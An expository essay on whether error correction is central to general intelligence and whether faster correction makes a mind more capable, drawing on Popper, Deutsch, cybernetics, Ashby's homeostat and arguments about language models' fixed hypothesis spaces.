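# Is error correction central to general intelligence, and does faster correction help?

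## The two questions and the terms they depend on

Error correction is any process in which a system detects a mismatch between what it does and what it should do, then changes to reduce it. An autopilot does this when wind pushes the plane off course, cells do it when they copy DNA, and people do it when they reread a letter before sending it. Some thinkers have held that intelligence is largely error correction. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that knowledge grows when people make guesses and discard the bad ones, and the physicist David Deutsch built a theory of minds on that idea. In the 1940s, the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, explained purposeful behaviour by error correction. Other researchers think this view reverses cause and effect. They see learning as inference from evidence, and the fall in errors as a result of good inference.

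The first question is whether error correction is central to general intelligence. The second is whether a mind becomes more capable if it corrects its errors faster. A person can say yes to one and no to the other, though the two are easy to confuse, because if thinking is correcting errors, more corrections per second sounds like more thought. Deutsch comes close to saying yes to the first and no to the second. In an interview for Conversations with Tyler (2021), he called error correction "the whole point of what human thought is", yet he gives speed a minor role. Someone who finds error correction overrated can still expect a fast computer to outthink a slow one.

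### The correction loop

A correction loop is a cycle of trying something, detecting an error, making a change, and keeping what works. For example, someone in an unfamiliar shower wants water at 38 °C, but it comes out at 30 °C. She turns the tap a little towards hot, waits for the warmer water to travel down the pipe, feels it, and turns the tap again. Once the water is right, she leaves the tap alone.

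The error here is the gap of 8 degrees, which is the kind of error engineers usually mean. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a founding paper of cybernetics, defined error as the difference between a thing's current state and the final state that counts as its purpose. A false theory fits that definition badly because nobody can measure how far it is from the truth, though it can still clash with an observation or contradict itself. So the word needs a wider sense, in which an error is a mismatch between what a system does, predicts or asserts and a goal, an observation or a standard of criticism.

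An error signal is information about the mismatch that reaches the system and can change it. If the bather's hand is numb, the water is still 8 degrees too cold, but she gets no signal and has no reason to touch the tap. If she felt only discomfort, the same for hot and cold, she would get a signal but not know which way to turn the tap.

The words "can change it" also matter. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, gives the example of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. During training, errors in predicting the next piece of text durably change the model's internal settings. In ordinary use, a mistake typically leaves those settings unchanged, although it may affect the rest of that conversation.

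### General intelligence

General intelligence is harder to define. The simplest definition is the ability to solve new problems across many domains, rather than a narrow skill such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) similarly defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) emphasizes learning, because with enough training data a system can become skilled at almost any one task without being able to learn the next. Psychologists have an older concept of general intelligence, which they measure with mental tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have argued about the term largely without consulting the psychology literature.

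*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts current definitions of intelligence into four families: breadth of tasks, transfer from one task to another, a list of capabilities, and a single unifying mechanism. The idea that intelligence just is error correction belongs to the last family. Including error correction in the definition answers the question of whether it is central before any evidence is examined. Thomas does this by defining a general intelligence as a system that can create and improve explanations without bound, through a cycle of conjecture, criticism and error correction. He presents his definitions as proposed conventions, not as findings.

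Definitions of general intelligence also differ on whether speed counts. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a machine with a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted abilities, one of which is speed at simple tasks such as reading, comparing and reacting. A machine that matched the adult at everything else but took a year over each answer could score no more than 90%. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes the speed of adaptation to new tasks the measure itself. Under the definition in *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), however, a system need only be able to acquire competence in any domain "given sufficient time and information", so a very slow mind qualifies. This disagreement is old. Legg and Hutter recount that Francis Galton's early tests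 measured reaction times, among other things, while Alfred Binet, who made the first modern-style intelligence test in 1905, preferred more complex mental tasks.

The plain definition is worth keeping because it mentions neither errors nor speed, and so leaves both questions open. Goldfeder and colleagues object that humans are not general at all. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player ever, whom an ordinary chess program beats easily. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. The plain definition withstands the objection, and makes the dispute less important, because "many domains" does not mean all domains.

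### Three meanings of "central"

In its weakest sense, "central" means necessary: no system could be generally intelligent without error correction. Bakshi gives a usable test for necessity, which is whether a system with the property removed could still acquire competence across all domains or would fail in some substantial class of them. Humans are, as Bakshi says, the only agreed example of general intelligence, so it is hard to distinguish what any general intelligence must have from what humans happen to have. Whether today's AI systems are another example again depends on the definition. Even if error correction is necessary, it may be only one of many requirements, since Bakshi lists twenty-three candidates.

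"Central" could also mean sufficient, so that anything that corrects errors is intelligent. In this form the claim is false, and the usual counterexample is a thermostat, which switches the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), the computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat can believe the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. But he treated it as a limiting case, like the number one in arithmetic, with a stone as zero. A defender might answer, perhaps rightly, that a thermostat has too little error correction, or the wrong kind. Thomas, for instance, requires open-ended discovery of errors and unbounded correction of them. The claim then depends on "open-ended" and "unbounded", and concerns what distinguishes general intelligence from everything else that corrects errors.

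The remaining meaning of "central" is that error correction distinguishes general intelligence from narrow skill. Error correction alone can't distinguish them, because thermostats correct errors too. The difference would have to lie in how a general intelligence corrects errors, or in which errors it can correct. Deutsch looks for the difference in explanation. In his view, a dog's genes contain knowledge, but that knowledge is fixed and doesn't amount to understanding. Thomas looks for the difference in the hypothesis space, the set of hypotheses a learner can represent. A general system can change this set, whereas a narrow one searches the set its designers gave it.

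So the open questions are whether general intelligence requires error correction and whether error correction is what distinguishes it from narrow intelligence. Different evidence would settle each. A single general intelligence that never corrected an error would refute the claim that error correction is necessary. A narrow system that corrected errors in just the way people do would refute only the claim that error correction is what makes people different.

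### Four meanings of "faster"

The bather in the shower could correct the temperature "faster" in at least four ways.

- She could think faster. Computing speed is the number of operations a mind or machine performs per second. A bather with ten times the computing speed notices the cold slightly sooner and then waits for the pipe like everyone else.
- The plumber could shorten the pipe. Delay is the time between an error arising and the correction taking effect, and much of it often lies outside the mind that does the correcting.
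- She could turn the tap further each time. Gain is the fraction of a detected error that one step corrects. With a gain of one half, the gap of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. With a gain of one it closes in a single step, and with a gain above one the water comes out too hot.
- She could try several settings at once. With one tap this is impossible, but ten friends in ten identical showers could each try a different setting and compare notes after one wait.

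Rosenblueth and colleagues noted in 1943 that machines and animals rely on different items on this list. A television receiver of the time handled an image one point after another, at about 20 million points a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry only about a thousand impulses a second, but the eye compensates with roughly 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working in parallel.

Arguments about fast minds are mostly about computing speed. The "speed of adaptation" that Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure is a mixture, because how soon a learner masters a new task depends on all four and on how much it learns from each error.

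### Guessing a number

A guessing game shows how large that last factor can be. One player picks a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000, and another has to guess it.

If the guesser hears only "wrong" after each miss, each miss rules out one number. The right number is equally likely to turn up at any point in the search, so finding it takes about 500,000 guesses on average.

Now suppose the guesser hears "higher" or "lower" after each guess. A good strategy is to start at 500,000, move to 250,000 if the answer is "lower", and keep halving the range. Twenty guesses are always enough, because twenty halvings can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities, but nineteen may not be, because 2¹⁹ is only 524,288. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2008) gives the same figures for a version with yes-or-no questions.

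The guesser who hears only "wrong" would have to guess about 25,000 times as fast to keep up, since 500,000 divided by 20 is 25,000. Even that speed would not be enough if the range doubled to two million, because the guesser with the better signal would need one more guess while the other would need another 500,000 on average. Guessing twice as fast halves the time either player takes, but speed can't make up for the poorer signal unless it grows almost as quickly as the range does.

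Parallel trials can substitute for speed. If 25,000 people divide the range among themselves, each has 40 numbers to try, and one of them will hit the target after about 20 rounds, even if they are told only that a guess is wrong. The player who hears "higher" or "lower" bases each guess on the last answer, but could instead ask questions that don't depend on earlier answers. Denker (2007) points out in *Twenty Questions* that an expert at the word-guessing version can write down all twenty questions beforehand. The same can be done with numbers by writing them in binary, as strings of twenty zeros and ones, and asking about each digit. Twenty people could ask those questions at the same time and finish in one round.

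A signal can also be wrong. *Binary Search, the Ulam game and Coding Theory* quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who wondered how many questions a player would need if the other could lie once or twice. For one lie the answer is 25. With *q* questions, each number could produce *q* + 1 different strings of answers, one with no lie and one for each place where the lie might fall. No two numbers may share a string, so 1,000,000 × (*q* + 1) can be at most 2^*q*, the number of possible strings. That fails at 24 questions and holds at 25, and Osthus and Watkinson give a strategy that succeeds with 25. Allowing one lie therefore adds five questions, far fewer than hearing only "wrong" would add.

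The number-guessing example makes the error signal look more useful than it often is. "Higher" helps only because the guesser already knows that numbers come in order. Someone guessing a password has no such order to use, and many practical problems lie somewhere between the two. Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, describes a common middle case. The learner finds out how good its action was but not what would have been better, so it has to try alternatives, compare the results and favour the ones that did well.

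### Where people stand

On whether error correction is central:

- Critical rationalists, who follow Popper and Deutsch, hold that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, and that a general intelligence is a universal explainer, able to create any explanation that is possible at all.
- Cyberneticians such as Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal drives action that shrinks the gap.
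- *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026) makes perhaps the broadest claim, that error correction may be the "computational backbone of intelligence itself" in living tissue, minds and AI models alike.
- Those who see learning as inference hold that a mind revises its beliefs as probability theory prescribes and that shrinking errors are a by-product, a family of views in which Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, places the Bayesian account of the brain and Karl Friston's free-energy principle.

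On whether speed makes a mind more capable:

- Deutsch, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch* episode, argues that brains are limited only in speed and memory and that people can add both with better hardware, so a faster mind is not a different kind of mind.
- Toby Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) takes the sceptical side with an idea adapted from the writer Vernor Vinge: a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess.
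- Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose argument Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls the most compelling one for runaway progress, expect speed to compound, because once computers do the research on computers, each doubling brings the next one sooner.

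## Popper and Deutsch on growing knowledge by removing errors

Karl Popper (1902–1994) held that all knowledge grows by guessing and then looking for what is wrong with the guesses. The idea goes back to his youth in Vienna, where he heard Einstein lecture and volunteered in a clinic run by the psychologist Alfred Adler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the contrast between the two men struck him strongly. Adler and Sigmund Freud could explain any human behaviour, so nothing anyone did could count against their theories. Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards the Sun as it passes, so the theory would have been false if the light had gone straight.

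### Guesses and refutations

A theory such as "all swans are white" covers every swan that has lived or ever will. Nobody can check them all, and however many white swans people see, the next one could be black. So observations never prove a universal theory, as David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century. One black swan, however, refutes it. In general, if a theory T implies an observation O, then:

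- seeing O leaves open whether T is true, because false theories can have true consequences;
- finding that O doesn't happen shows that T is false.

Popper concluded that people invent theories rather than derive them from observations, and then use observations to get rid of the false ones. He called a theory that has survived severe tests "corroborated", meaning that it is the best available so far. He denied that surviving tests makes a theory true. He also denied that it makes a theory probable, which is much more controversial.

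Much of this testing needs no experiment. Before testing a theory's predictions, scientists following Popper's procedure check whether it contradicts itself, whether it rules anything out, and whether it improves on existing theories. A refutation isn't final, since a swan that looks black might be a white one covered in soot. Popper compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict, because the jury has to agree on what happened before anyone can act on it, but the decision can be revised if a court reopens the case.

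### Popper's schema and the orbit of Mercury

Popper (1966), in *Objective Knowledge*, summed up the process in four steps:

P1 → TT → EE → P2

In Popper's schema, P1 is a problem, TT is a tentative theory meant to solve it, EE is the attempt to eliminate errors from that theory, and P2 is the new problem that results. Popper also drew a branching version, in which people propose several theories for the same problem and criticise each one. The history of Mercury's orbit fits the branching version well.

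- **P1:** The long axis of Mercury's orbit slowly turns around the Sun. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that it turns slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity could account for. The excess is 43 arcseconds per century, so small that it takes about 8,400 years to add up to one degree.
- **TT:** In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier suggested that unseen matter near the Sun, perhaps a planet, was pulling on Mercury. People called the planet Vulcan. In 1915 Einstein proposed general relativity, which treats gravity as the curvature of space and time and yields the extra 43 arcseconds with no extra planet.
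- **EE:** Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades and never found it. General relativity also implied that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure. Arthur Eddington and his colleagues measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919, and their results favoured Einstein.
- **P2:** General relativity is inconsistent with quantum theory, the physics of the very small, so at least one of them is false. Finding a theory that covers both subjects is the problem of quantum gravity.

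In the actual history, Einstein mainly wanted to fit gravity into his earlier theory of relativity, and he used Mercury's orbit as a check.

Popper judged progress by how far the new problem (P2) is from the original one (P1). The Vulcan hypothesis made little progress by that measure, because astronomers still had their original problem after the searches failed. Einstein's theory made much more, because it led from an oddity in Mercury's orbit to a question about all of physics.

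In science, removing an error usually uncovers a new and deeper problem, so Popper's kind of error correction doesn't end the way adjusting a shower does, with the error shrinking to nothing. Popper also wrote that error elimination is "only part of our critical discussion", because people also compare theories on how well they solve the original problem and how interesting the new problems are.

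### From the amoeba to Einstein

Popper applied the same schema to evolution. A species has to solve the problem of producing offspring, and variants that fail disappear. Success can create a new problem, such as parents and offspring crowding each other out. He speculated that some single-celled organisms solved the crowding problem by pooling their resources, and so became the first multicellular organisms.

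In Popper's view, an amoeba and Einstein both learn by trial and the elimination of error, but Einstein looks for his errors while the amoeba avoids them. Einstein can do this safely because he can write his theory down and let other people criticize it. If the theory fails, he can publish another, whereas an amoeba that is wrong about what is safe to eat dies.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell generalised this idea in 1960 as "blind variation and selective retention". He argued that every process that gains knowledge needs a source of variation, a consistent way to select among the variants, and a way to preserve those selected. These are mutation, survival and heredity in evolution, and new ideas, criticism and memory in thinking.

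Campbell called variation "blind" when being right doesn't make a variant any more likely to turn up. Blind variation doesn't have to be random. A ship's radar, for example, sweeps the horizon in a regular pattern, but the sweep is blind because the beam goes out in every direction whether or not another ship is there.

The obvious objection is that people seldom guess blindly. A doctor, for example, uses shortcuts to choose which drugs to try. Campbell replied that these shortcuts are knowledge produced by earlier rounds of blind trial and selection. His reply is plausible, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because a defender can explain any case of foresight by pointing to earlier blind trials that nobody recorded.

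### Explanations that are hard to vary

Deutsch keeps most of Popper's account but centres it on explanations, whereas Popper's logical argument concerns predictions. Deutsch thinks a good explanation accounts for the facts and is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would stop it from accounting for them.

A review in Today of Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* gives the example of the seasons. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter Persephone is away. The story would work just as well with a different goddess or a different grief. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year. This implies that Argentina has winter in July. If Argentina and Greece had winter at the same time, no small change to the tilt theory would save it.

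In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, Deutsch (2015) calls an explanation bad to the extent that it seems not to account for the facts, seems to conflict with other good explanations, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. He says people reject the overwhelming majority of theories on such grounds, without experiment.

So an experiment alone can create a problem for a theory but can't refute it. Refutation also requires a rival theory that explains the same facts better. For example, astronomers knew for over fifty years that Mercury's orbit didn't quite match the predictions of Newton's theory, but most of them kept the theory until Einstein offered a better one.

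For Deutsch, an error can be a failure to explain as well as a clash with observation, so a theory can fail without making a false prediction. Suppose one theory allows a lamp to flash any colour, while a rival explains why it must flash red. If the lamp then flashes red a hundred times in a row, Deutsch counts the first theory as refuted because it can't explain why the lamp is always red.

The weak point is that nobody has a scale for how hard an explanation is to vary. Deutsch accepts that people applying his criteria may disagree, but thinks this is harmless because they can each pursue their own research and see whose theory runs into problems.

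### Universal explainers

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, traces human intelligence to imitation. A child who watches an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling can't copy the adult's thoughts, and has to guess what the actions are for. Most guesses are wrong at first, so guessing is useless without a way to correct the guesses. Deutsch thinks this ability to guess and correct evolved to pass on existing customs, and that people hardly used it to invent anything for hundreds of thousands of years.

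Deutsch also claims that people's ability to explain things has no limits, which makes every person a universal explainer. His argument has a hardware part and a software part. For the hardware part, he argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the brain can run any program a computer can. This is easy to accept, since anyone with enough time and paper can work through a program by hand.

But universal hardware isn't enough. Deutsch said on Sana's podcast *Strange Loop* that a chess program runs on the same kind of hardware and explains nothing. So the difference must lie in the brain's software, and he says that nobody yet understands that kind of program. He thinks there is no limit to what it can understand, because believing in a permanent barrier would be like believing in the supernatural, since anything beyond the barrier might as well be the work of Zeus. This is the weakest step in the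 argument, because the way a mind is built could limit it without any supernatural barrier in nature.

According to The Deep Dish's *Book Review*, Deutsch thinks explanatory ability is all or nothing. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he compares it to other "jumps to universality", such as the invention of the alphabet. A writing system with one picture per word needs a new picture for every new word, while an alphabet can spell every word in the language, including words nobody has coined yet.

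Error correction, in a different sense, is essential to these jumps. If each copy of a recording is made from the last and loses 1% of the signal, only about 37% is left after a hundred copies. A scribe copying text does better, because she reads a smudged "e" as an "e" and writes a clean one. Without such correction, small errors would accumulate and ruin any long computation.

Deutsch relies on two kinds of error correction, one that preserves information and one that improves theories. On Conversations with Tyler, he called error correction the whole point of human thought while explaining why a stray cosmic ray hitting his brain wouldn't reverse an important decision. That example is more about the stability of thought than the growth of knowledge.

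#### Did people make the jump?

In the same interview, Tyler Cowen asked what sudden break in evolution could have separated people from other animals. Deutsch answered that there can't have been one, because evolution is gradual. He guessed that brains gained room for more and more learned behaviour, until some of it was too complex to copy without understanding its purpose. Ability could still have jumped, since gradual growth can cross a threshold. But he conceded there is very little evidence about the prehistory of ideas.

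Deutsch offers evidence from living animals. The primatologist Richard Byrne watched gorillas that had learned a complicated way of getting at food. Some had injured thumbs, so one of the movements no longer achieved anything, but they still made it every time. Deutsch infers that they never knew what the movement was for.

A 2005 experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten shows why that inference is risky. They let young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children watch a person open a box to get a reward, with some useless pokes of a stick included. When the box was transparent, so the pokes were visibly useless, the chimpanzees mostly left them out, while the children mostly copied them. Deutsch's reasoning would imply that only the chimpanzees understood the box.

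Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, described a cat that climbs onto a counter and leaps at a door handle without having seen another cat do it. This looks like a conjecture followed by a test. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a sophisticated program that works in new surroundings. He may be right, but such a program could account for nearly anything an animal did, which makes it a bad explanation by his own standard. His argument is stronger when he points to something no animal does, such as telling a story.

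Patel also objected that more than a fifth of American adults can't total a bank deposit slip, so it is hard to believe they could all work out quantum computing. Deutsch attributed such differences to culture and interest rather than hardware, except in cases of brain damage. His claim is about what people could explain eventually, so differences in how easily they learn don't refute it, but this also makes it hard to say what evidence would.

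### What would convince Deutsch

Deutsch doesn't think anyone can test for general intelligence by checking outputs against a fixed standard. Programmers improved chess engines by narrowing the search to moves likely to win, while a person can get bored with winning and invent a different game. On *Strange Loop* he gave the example of a gardener who keeps changing her idea of what the garden should be as she works on it.

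On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked David Deutsch what would change his mind about language models. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI…* quotes the question. Altman asked whether it would be enough if a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it was thinking about and why it had chosen to work on them. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch replied, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

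Windows Central objected that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering many other subjects. That would be a good objection if the solution were the whole test, but Deutsch cares about the story behind it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". A mind that had found the problem for itself, guessed at answers and criticised them would have gone through Popper's whole schema, starting with P1, the initial problem. AI's successes with famous open problems in mathematics don't pass this test by themselves, because people had already chosen the problems.

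The test has a gap, though, because a language model can write a convincing story about how it reached an answer whether or not the story is true. Someone would have to check the story against what the model did. On *Strange Loop*, Deutsch gave a different standard: the sign of progress would be a theory of how general intelligence works, not anything in the machine. The two answers are hard to reconcile, unless he thinks a good enough story could convince people before anyone had the theory.

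### Thomas's fixed hypothesis space

Marcus Thomas has tried to make these ideas precise enough to apply to AI systems. Thomas defines knowledge as information that helps to cause its own survival, which covers genes as well as theories. A system learns when it uses signs of error to embed knowledge durably in its internal state. Intelligence is the efficiency with which it creates explanatory knowledge, so a pocket calculator contains knowledge but has no intelligence. He then puts three questions to any theory of general intelligence:

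- How do a system's errors, both visible and hidden, change as it acts and learns?
- Which errors can it never correct with the hypotheses it is able to form?
- How does it come up with new hypotheses that bring those errors within reach, and how does it test them?

A simple example shows the idea behind the second question. Suppose a learner can represent only straight lines, but the true curve is *y* = *x*². At *x* = −1, 0 and 1, the true values are 1, 0 and 1. The line with the smallest squared error is flat at 2/3, which is wrong at all three points. Measuring the same points more times won't fix this, so the learner has to become able to represent curves.

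Thomas argues that language models are in this position. He writes a model's hypothesis space as

*H* = { *p*θ : θ ∈ Θ }

Here θ is the model's internal settings, Θ is the set of all values they could take, and *p*θ gives the probability of each possible next piece of text. Training changes θ, but the result is always a member of *H*. Only a design change, such as a new vocabulary or an external memory, changes *H* itself, and engineers make those changes, not the model.

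He is especially worried about cause and effect. A falling barometer comes before a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. We can't learn this from records of barometers and storms alone, because different causal arrangements can produce the same records.

#### A model that runs programs

The claim looks much weaker when a model can write and run programs. Language models normally give every possible next piece of text at least a tiny probability, so a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces can produce any of 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts a thousand pieces long, including programs that fit curves or simulate the weather. A model with fixed settings can therefore still write a hypothesis that is new to it, test it against data and use the error to write a better one.

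Thomas could correctly reply that the engineers who connected the model to a computer enlarged its hypothesis space from outside, but they only have to do this once. Afterwards, the model's difficulty is finding a good hypothesis among 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts and noticing when all its current ones are bad. These weaknesses in search and criticism may be serious, and researchers can measure them, but they don't show that any hypothesis is out of reach in principle.

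Thomas says that when a chatbot seems to discover something in conversation, the person is often doing the criticism, by asking pointed questions, dropping the bad answers and remembering the good ones. He calls this "borrowed intelligence". A model that runs and tests its own programs gets some of that criticism from the computer.

#### A brain with a fixed design

Thomas's argument also implies that people can't be generally intelligent, although he starts by assuming they are. Genes determine the brain's cell types, their rough layout and the rules by which their connections change. If θ stands for every pattern of connections a brain could have, then learning moves a person around inside a fixed set too. Deutsch's view makes this problem worse for Thomas, because a universal computer also has a fixed repertoire, which consists of every program there is.

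Thomas might answer that he means concepts. Newton had no concept of curved spacetime and Einstein did, so physicists enlarged their hypothesis space even though their brains kept the same design. This is reasonable, but then Thomas can no longer argue from design, because if people can gain new concepts with a fixed architecture, a fixed architecture doesn't show that a language model can't. A better-supported difference is that a brain changes its connections while thinking, whereas a model's settings usually stay the same while people use it.

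### Where the guesses come from

Popper's critics have long complained that he explains how people get rid of bad theories but not how they think of good ones. Popper and Deutsch both concede this. Popper liked to quote Einstein's remark that no logical path leads to the laws of physics, and Deutsch says the scientific method doesn't prescribe how to make conjectures.

The gap matters because there are too many wrong programs to eliminate. Someone who threw out a trillion every second would not noticeably reduce a total of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, so anyone who succeeds must start from guesses far better than chance.

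Popper's followers can reply that criticism improves guesses as well as eliminating bad ones. After the search for Vulcan failed, any new theory of gravity had to explain the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit and still predict the other planets' orbits correctly, which ruled out most ideas before anyone wrote them down. Deutsch adds that people criticise their ideas while forming them, so guessing and criticism can't be cleanly separated. Campbell would say that a talent for guessing is itself the product of past selection.

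These replies make a good case that error correction is necessary, since even excellent guessers are often wrong. They support less strongly the claim that error correction sets general intelligence apart. When Deutsch explains what people have and chess engines lack, he talks about creativity, the choice of problems and freedom from a fixed goal, which mostly belong to conjecture rather than criticism.

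### Which assumption is false?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that scientists never test a theory in isolation. To predict where a planet will be, an astronomer needs Newton's law, a list of the other bodies that pull on the planet, a theory of how telescopes work and much else. If the prediction fails, she can deduce only that at least one of these assumptions is false. With ten assumptions, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations of false ones.

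Astronomers faced this problem twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier kept Newton's law and proposed that an unseen planet was responsible. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. He also proposed an unseen planet to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted path, but this time Newton's law was at fault. In both cases, he could not tell from the planet's position alone which assumption to give up.

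Popper accepted that scientists must always take some background knowledge for granted, and thought that repeated tests would usually show where the error was. Deutsch's more specific answer is that although logic allows countless ways to account for a failed prediction, people rarely have more than one or two good explanations to choose from. In 2011 physicists measured particles called neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. They could have concluded that Einstein's theory of relativity was wrong, but nobody came up with a good new theory that would explain the result, and the good explanation turned out to be a badly attached optical cable.

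This answers Duhem well enough to explain how science works. It also shows that the error signal contributes only a small part of the correction. A failed prediction is like hearing "wrong" in the guessing game, without "higher" or "lower", so scientists have to use everything else they know to work out what to change.

### Is a new theory a correction?

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn doubted that scientists who replace a major theory are correcting a mistake. He argued that scientists normally work within a shared framework, or paradigm, and when a result comes out wrong they blame the researcher, not the framework. A revolution changes the framework, along with which problems people think are worth solving and what counts as a good solution. The two sides then have no common standard by which one could show the other to be wrong. Scientists can even lose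 explanations they once had. Eighteenth-century chemists explained why metals resemble one another by saying that they all contain a substance called phlogiston, and the chemists who abandoned phlogiston had no other explanation for a long time.

Popper needed to explain how a new theory could be better than an old one even if both were false. He proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false ones without having fewer true ones. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently showed that this definition fails for false theories. Suppose the new theory has a false consequence F and a true consequence T that the old theory lacked. Then "F and T" is a false statement that follows from the new theory but not from the old one. So a false theory can't gain truths without gaining falsehoods, and a similar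 argument shows that it can't lose falsehoods without losing truths. Popper admitted the mistake but kept the idea of closeness to the truth as an informal guide.

The better reply to Kuhn comes from particular cases. When gravity is weak and speeds are low, Einstein's equations give almost exactly Newton's results. So they explain why Newton's theory worked so well for most of the planets, and why it failed slightly for Mercury, the closest to the Sun. Someone who had only used Newton's concepts could still check the 43 arcseconds. It therefore seems fair to call the change from Newton's theory to Einstein's a correction.

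Other cases are less clear, and Deutsch doesn't claim that a better explanation is always a truer one. He says that scientists correct apparent flaws in the hope of correcting real ones, and that no method can guarantee they will succeed. If he is right, people can tell that they have solved a problem they couldn't solve with the old theory, but they can't tell whether they are closer to the truth.

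## Cybernetics and control by error

While Popper and Deutsch wrote mainly about errors in theories, the cyberneticians of the 1940s and 1950s studied errors in action, such as a gun pointing behind the plane it should hit. They wanted one theory to cover machines, animals and brains, and they gave error correction a larger role than anyone had before. They also proved that a system that detects disturbances only through its own errors can never achieve perfect control.

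### Purpose as negative feedback

Scientists had come to distrust talk of purpose, because it seemed to mean that a future event, the goal, causes what happens now. Rosenblueth and colleagues replaced the future event with a present signal. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose in their sense, because it steers by the gap between where it is heading and where the target is. Similarly, someone who lifts a glass of water chooses the goal, and the muscles follow without the person deciding how far each one should contract. A clock has no purpose in this sense, even though people build it for one, because it doesn't move towards any final state.

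"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concludes that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", but then describes purposeful behaviour that has none. A snake's strike at a frog is probably over before a signal could travel from the snake's eye to its brain and on to its muscles, so the snake can't adjust if the frog jumps.

The two statements are consistent only because of the reason given for the general claim, which was that reaching a goal takes some signals from the goal "at some time". The snake sees the frog before it strikes. But this reading weakens the claim, since seeing where a frog is isn't the same as detecting an error. Error correction may still happen over a longer period, though it doesn't guide the strike itself. A snake that misses might aim better next time, and snakes that always missed would have starved and left no descendants.

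The 1943 paper also gives prediction a larger role than its main claim suggests. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat chasing a mouse has to predict the mouse's path and run towards where it is about to be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict two paths, the target's and the stone's, and shooting with a bow takes prediction of a still higher order. Rosenblueth and colleagues guessed that this capacity for higher-order prediction might be part of what separates people from other mammals. If they were right, human intelligence is distinguished by how far people can see ahead rather than by feedback, which amoebas also use.

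### A machine that changed its own wiring

Negative feedback works only if it is connected the right way round. When a plane rolls to the right, the autopilot must move the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings, to roll it back to the left. If a mechanic connects the ailerons in reverse, the autopilot makes every roll worse until the plane crashes.

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked how brains get connected the right way round when genes don't specify the details. A kitten meeting its first fire may spit at it, dab at it or walk almost into it, but later it settles at a comfortable distance. A student using a microscope finds that an object to the right of centre moves to the centre if she pushes the slide further right. People aren't born with this reversed connection between hand and eye, so the student is clumsy for a few days until she acquires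 it.

Ashby described a system with two loops, which he called ultrastable. The inner loop is ordinary feedback between the animal and its surroundings. The outer loop responds to a few essential variables, such as body temperature, which must stay within limits for the animal to live. When one goes outside its limits, the outer loop keeps rewiring the inner loop until the variables stay within them. The new wiring can be random.

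Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to demonstrate this. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and the position of each magnet controlled the electric current that its unit sent to the others. If he pushed a magnet aside, it swung back to the centre when the settings were good, but the magnets swung further and further out when they were bad. When a magnet reached about 45 degrees, a relay closed and a switch moved to its next position, which changed the strength and direction of the currents. Each unit had a switch with 25 positions, so the machine had 25⁴ = 390,625 possible settings. Ashby took the values for these settings from a published table of random numbers.

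In one test he used a single unit and reversed a connection, so that the current pushed the magnet away from the centre instead of back towards it. The switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to work. He reversed the connection again, and this time three settings failed before the fourth succeeded. Later he tied two of the magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. The machine reached a setting that was stable with the fibre in place, but became unstable again when he took the fibre off.

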